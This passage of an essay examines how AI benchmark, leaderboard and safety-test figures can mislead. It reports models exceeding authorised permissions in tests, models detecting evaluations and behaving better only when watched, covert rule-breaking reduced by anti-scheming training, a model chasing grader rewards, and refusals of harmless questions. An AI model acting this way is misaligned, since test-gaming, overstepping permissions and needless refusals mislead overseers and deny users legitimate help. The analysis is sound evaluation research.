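ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The median number of actions they took on each completed level became the human baseline. The score compares the model's actions with that baseline, so it measures how efficiently the model plays, not just the share of games it wins. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%.

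The two setups differ in what information the model can retain. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the private reasoning from earlier moves and summarises long conversations.

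OpenAI had argued for this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. At the time, the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings in official scoring to keep comparisons fair.

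Tesla's mapped route in 2016 helped its car on only one road, whereas OpenAI's memory features work in every game and customers can use them. The adapted score is therefore a reasonable guide to what a customer would get. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions, although a common interface may suit some models more than others.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of those levels.

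| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the best results with each setup, but they come from different effort levels. At high effort, the gap was 45 points. The adapted runs cost less, so the higher score did not come from spending more on computing.

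OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize published both this score and a lower one from a different setup the same day, and promised to label the two setups on its leaderboard. Readers could therefore find the lower score immediately, but anyone who didn't check could still see only one. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary page covering several benchmarks, gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, such as 100.00% for GPT-6.2.

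The choice of setup also changes the ranking. On the standard setup, Faisal reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The summary page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Argon at 97.5%, presumably all with adapters. The gap between first and third place shrinks from 31 points to less than three.

### Being right once and being right every time

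A model that scores 97% might fail on different questions each time or always on the same ones. A user can learn to avoid questions that the model always gets wrong but can't plan around random mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The Google researchers put each question to each model six times, then calculated the chance that the model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four variants four times.

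The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the 16-answer test, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, only about 61% of families would pass, so the mistakes must have clustered on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

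Small gaps between models on a single try grew large when the models had to be consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer test. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 points of the 29.4-point gap.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. This selection makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions, whereas a company that films its best run makes its system look better.

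The benchmark also doesn't show that the models are less consistent than people, because nobody asked a person for 16 answers in a row. Four people each answered the original question in every family once, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. This was below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of being correct each time would get all 16 right about 21% of the time.

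People and models make different mistakes. Before the researchers removed the hardest questions, people were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones. The models showed the opposite pattern, and 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading images. A manager who has seen a model solve a difficult logic problem therefore can't assume it will correctly count the boxes in a photograph.

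These were single questions answered without tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), covers agents that carry out longer tasks. It divides reliability into four parts and proposes twelve ways to measure them. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when the request is reworded or one of its tools fails. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety covers how often it breaks its instructions and how much harm its mistakes do.

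Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen much more. Their models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so the result may not hold for current ones. Their division of reliability into four parts is still useful because how an agent fails matters to its user. An agent that fails one task in ten but says when it is unsure may be easier to use than one that fails one in twenty and always sounds certain, because its user knows which work to check.

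### Llama 4 and the private variants

A company can also improve its ranking by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best. LMArena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and that developers could not download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and it changed its rules.

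Meta had named the experimental version in its announcement, where a careful reader could notice it. The rating was still misleading, because people use leaderboards to choose a model and they could not choose the version that was rated.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), argued that the problem went beyond Meta. LMArena let some companies test variants privately before a release, without having to publish every result. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. To see how much extra entries could help, they submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, which received ratings 17 points apart. Two slightly different versions of another model were 38 points apart.

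The benefit of 27 entries depends on why their ratings differ. The best of 27 results is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. If the variants are equally good and chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the winner will look about 20 points better than it is. If the variants differ in quality, the winner will also be a better model, at least by the voters' standards, and choosing it is ordinary product development.

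LMArena rejected much of the criticism, saying that its pre-release testing policy was public, that any developer could submit models, and that it published ratings only for models that companies released. This answers the concern about luck fairly well, because new votes after the release should gradually remove an undeserved 20 points. It answers the concern about access less well, because a company with 27 entries also gets 27 chances to learn what voters like, and longer or more flattering answers may win votes without being more useful. Publishing ratings only for released models also didn't protect readers from the Llama 4 rating, since the released Maverick was a different model from the one rated.

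Companies make a similar choice when they pick benchmarks for a launch announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls the graphs in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement "as always somewhat selected", with some including only OpenAI's own models. Readers can partly correct for this by looking at outside tests, but they can't know how many internal results the company left out.

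### How often people step in

The nearest counterpart to a disengagement count is a record of how often people step in while an AI agent works. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. The company gave the figure as evidence that AI was not yet building itself, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

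This count treats each code change as one unit, whether it is a corrected spelling or a redesign. Suppose an agent can do all the easy changes alone and none of the hard ones, and 12 in every 100 changes are easy. If engineers start splitting each easy change into two, there will be 24 easy changes for every 88 hard ones. The share needing a human will fall from 88% to 79%, although the agent is doing the same work. The share could also stay at 88% while the agent improves, if engineers respond by giving it harder tasks.

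Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives more detail about one product, the coding agent Claude Code. Users can approve each of the agent's actions in advance or let it proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

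Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption count to a change in how they supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see it going wrong. This explanation is more plausible than treating interruptions as a sign of bad work, which would suggest that the agent works worse for the people who trust it most.

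Many interruptions don't involve a mistake. Anthropic found that in about a third, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In others, the user thought the agent was too slow, already had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A developer could therefore reduce interruptions by making its agent ask more questions, without saving the user any time.

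Users can interrupt an agent less often because it works better, because they trust it more or because its tasks are easier, so intervention counts should be read alongside another measure. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is better evidence of improvement than the fall alone, because more trust or easier tasks would not normally double the success rate on hard ones. But Anthropic supplied both figures, and its staff probably also became better at giving instructions.

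A trusting user, like a trusting test driver, interrupts less often than a careful one and lets more mistakes through. A company could detect this by checking a random sample of the agent's finished work for mistakes users missed. It could measure the agent's progress separately by giving each new version the same set of tasks.

### A thousand prompts without a harmful answer

AI companies also report safety tests in which nothing went wrong. One OpenAI test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

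Even a short test could establish that the newer model was better, but showing that its failures are rare would take far more trials. A model with a 48% failure rate would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of getting through 20 independent trials without a failure. However, 20 trials without a failure would also be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

If a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.3%, by the rule of three. At a million uses a day, that would be up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, a company would need to test about 3 million prompts without a harmful answer.

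Running 3 million prompts is easier than driving RAND's 275 million miles, because a computer can send prompts day and night without endangering anyone. Judging the answers is harder. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, people will have to read about 3,000 false alarms. If the grader also misses some harmful answers, the test may find none even though the model gave some.

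The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. Safety test prompts almost never are, because testers write prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the bound can be too pessimistic for ordinary use. If only one use in 10,000 resembles the test prompts, a million uses a day would include 100 such cases, and a 0.3% failure rate on those would produce a harmful answer about once every three days.

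The same bound can be far too optimistic when someone is trying to cause harm. A person who finds a type of request that works 0.3% of the time and makes it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Unlike road hazards, attackers can also read test results and adapt to them. They invent requests that the testers didn't think of, and a clean record on the old prompts is poor evidence of how the model will handle new ones.

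A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models of the time could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. The study also found that recognising a test can affect this result. Models broke the rules less when their reasoning mentioned being tested, so part of the reduction may not carry over to real use.

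Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects one in 900 of 1,000 test prompts. Only the other 100 prompts show how it behaves when it treats the situation as real. If it fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 3% instead of 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that is up to 30,000 harmful answers instead of 3,000. The tester usually doesn't know which 100 prompts those were.

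Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, more tests of the same kind would produce more good results without showing how the system behaves outside them.

### A contract between the evidence and the claim

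In a September 2026 paper on compliance data, Lin and colleagues argue that people could misread data from medical AI, robots and software agents as they misread California's disengagement reports, because these systems also produce logs and incident reports that look like test results. They propose a general remedy for this kind of mistake.

They name five ways a measurement can fail to support a claim. The table gives an example of each from driving and from AI models.

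| Mismatch | Driving | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event counted is not the ability claimed | Treating few disengagements as safe driving | Treating few interruptions as good work |
| Exposure: the count lacks a suitable denominator | Crash totals without mileage | Incident totals without the number of uses |
| Domain: the claim covers conditions outside the data | Applying city crash rates to freeways | Applying results in English to other languages |
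| Capture: the records miss some events | Crashes that the carmaker never hears about | Harmful answers that users never report |
| Governance: an interested party controls the evidence | A company builds its own human baseline | A company chooses which scores to publish |

Lin and colleagues propose dealing with these mismatches through an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a claim assumes. Before looking at the numbers, an evaluator decides what claim or decision the evidence has to support, then defines the ability in question, the exposure, the conditions covered, how events are recorded, and who can see the data and repeat the analysis. Lin and colleagues want developers to do this before release, because a company that never logged how people used its system can't recover the denominator later.

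For the test of 1,000 prompts, the contract would require a company to say what it counts as harmful, who judges the answers, and how it chose the prompts. The company would also have to say whether the unit of exposure is a prompt or a whole conversation, and whether the tested model had the same safeguards and memory as the public version. A headline such as "0% harmful" lets a company leave these questions unanswered.

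The construct mismatch is probably the hardest problem to fix through documentation. Mowshowitz quotes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. He still considers the model "pretty misaligned" because it often misjudges what users want and pursues what an automatic grader will reward. The test may have measured permission and privacy accurately, but readers could easily take "alignment" to mean something much broader.

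Unlike a safety case, the contract sets conditions for claiming that one system performs better than another. It has no pass mark, so a company could fill it in honestly and still have very weak evidence. Its main use is to make that weakness visible to people deciding whether to rely on the claim. Lin and colleagues describe the contract as conceptual and say more research is needed on how well the idea transfers from driving to other fields.

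### Where the comparison with driving fails

Driving has an agreed unit of exposure, the mile. It is imperfect, but everyone can count it, and a city mile involves roughly the same amount of activity in one robotaxi as in another. AI use has no such unit. A prompt can ask for a synonym or start a week's work by hundreds of agents. If an agent does something harmful once in a million actions and a typical session has 200 actions, about one session in 5,000 includes a harmful action. A company could truthfully publish either rate, but the per-action rate sounds much safer.

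Using a different unit for each kind of work would help. Researchers could count software changes for coding agents and consultations for medical systems, just as transport researchers count flights as well as miles for aircraft. But the rates would not combine into one safety figure for a general-purpose model, and a company could still choose the unit that made its system look safest.

AI models also lack a general human baseline. Police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often programmers delete the wrong files or friends give dangerous medical advice. Researchers can build a baseline for a particular benchmark, as ARC Prize did with its 500 players. For some harms, it isn't clear what to compare the model with. A model that helps someone plan a crime might be compared with a human expert, a search engine or no help at all,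 and the result would be different each time.

The third difference is that RAND's calculation treats crashes as independent accidents, an assumption that fails more often for AI models than for cars. A shared software fault can break it even for cars, but millions of people may use the same AI model on the same day, and once someone posts a request that defeats its safeguards, anyone can copy it. A model could go a month with no serious incident and then have thousands in an afternoon, with no change to its software, so the month's average would be a poor guide to what followed.

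Agents that work together may also spread errors by passing on a wrong assumption or building on faulty code, whereas a bad decision by one car seldom makes a distant car drive worse. A hundred agents working on one project for a day therefore provide much less independent evidence than a hundred agents working on separate projects.

The harm from a failure also varies more for AI agents than for cars. Most car crashes injure only a few people, so a rate of injuries per million miles describes most of the danger. An AI agent's mistakes might range from a broken web page to the loss of a company's records. If one failure in 10,000 does most of the damage, a total count consists mainly of failures that hardly matter. Even in driving, where outcomes are much easier to rank, Waymo's comparison needs separate counts for airbag crashes, injuries and serious injuries.
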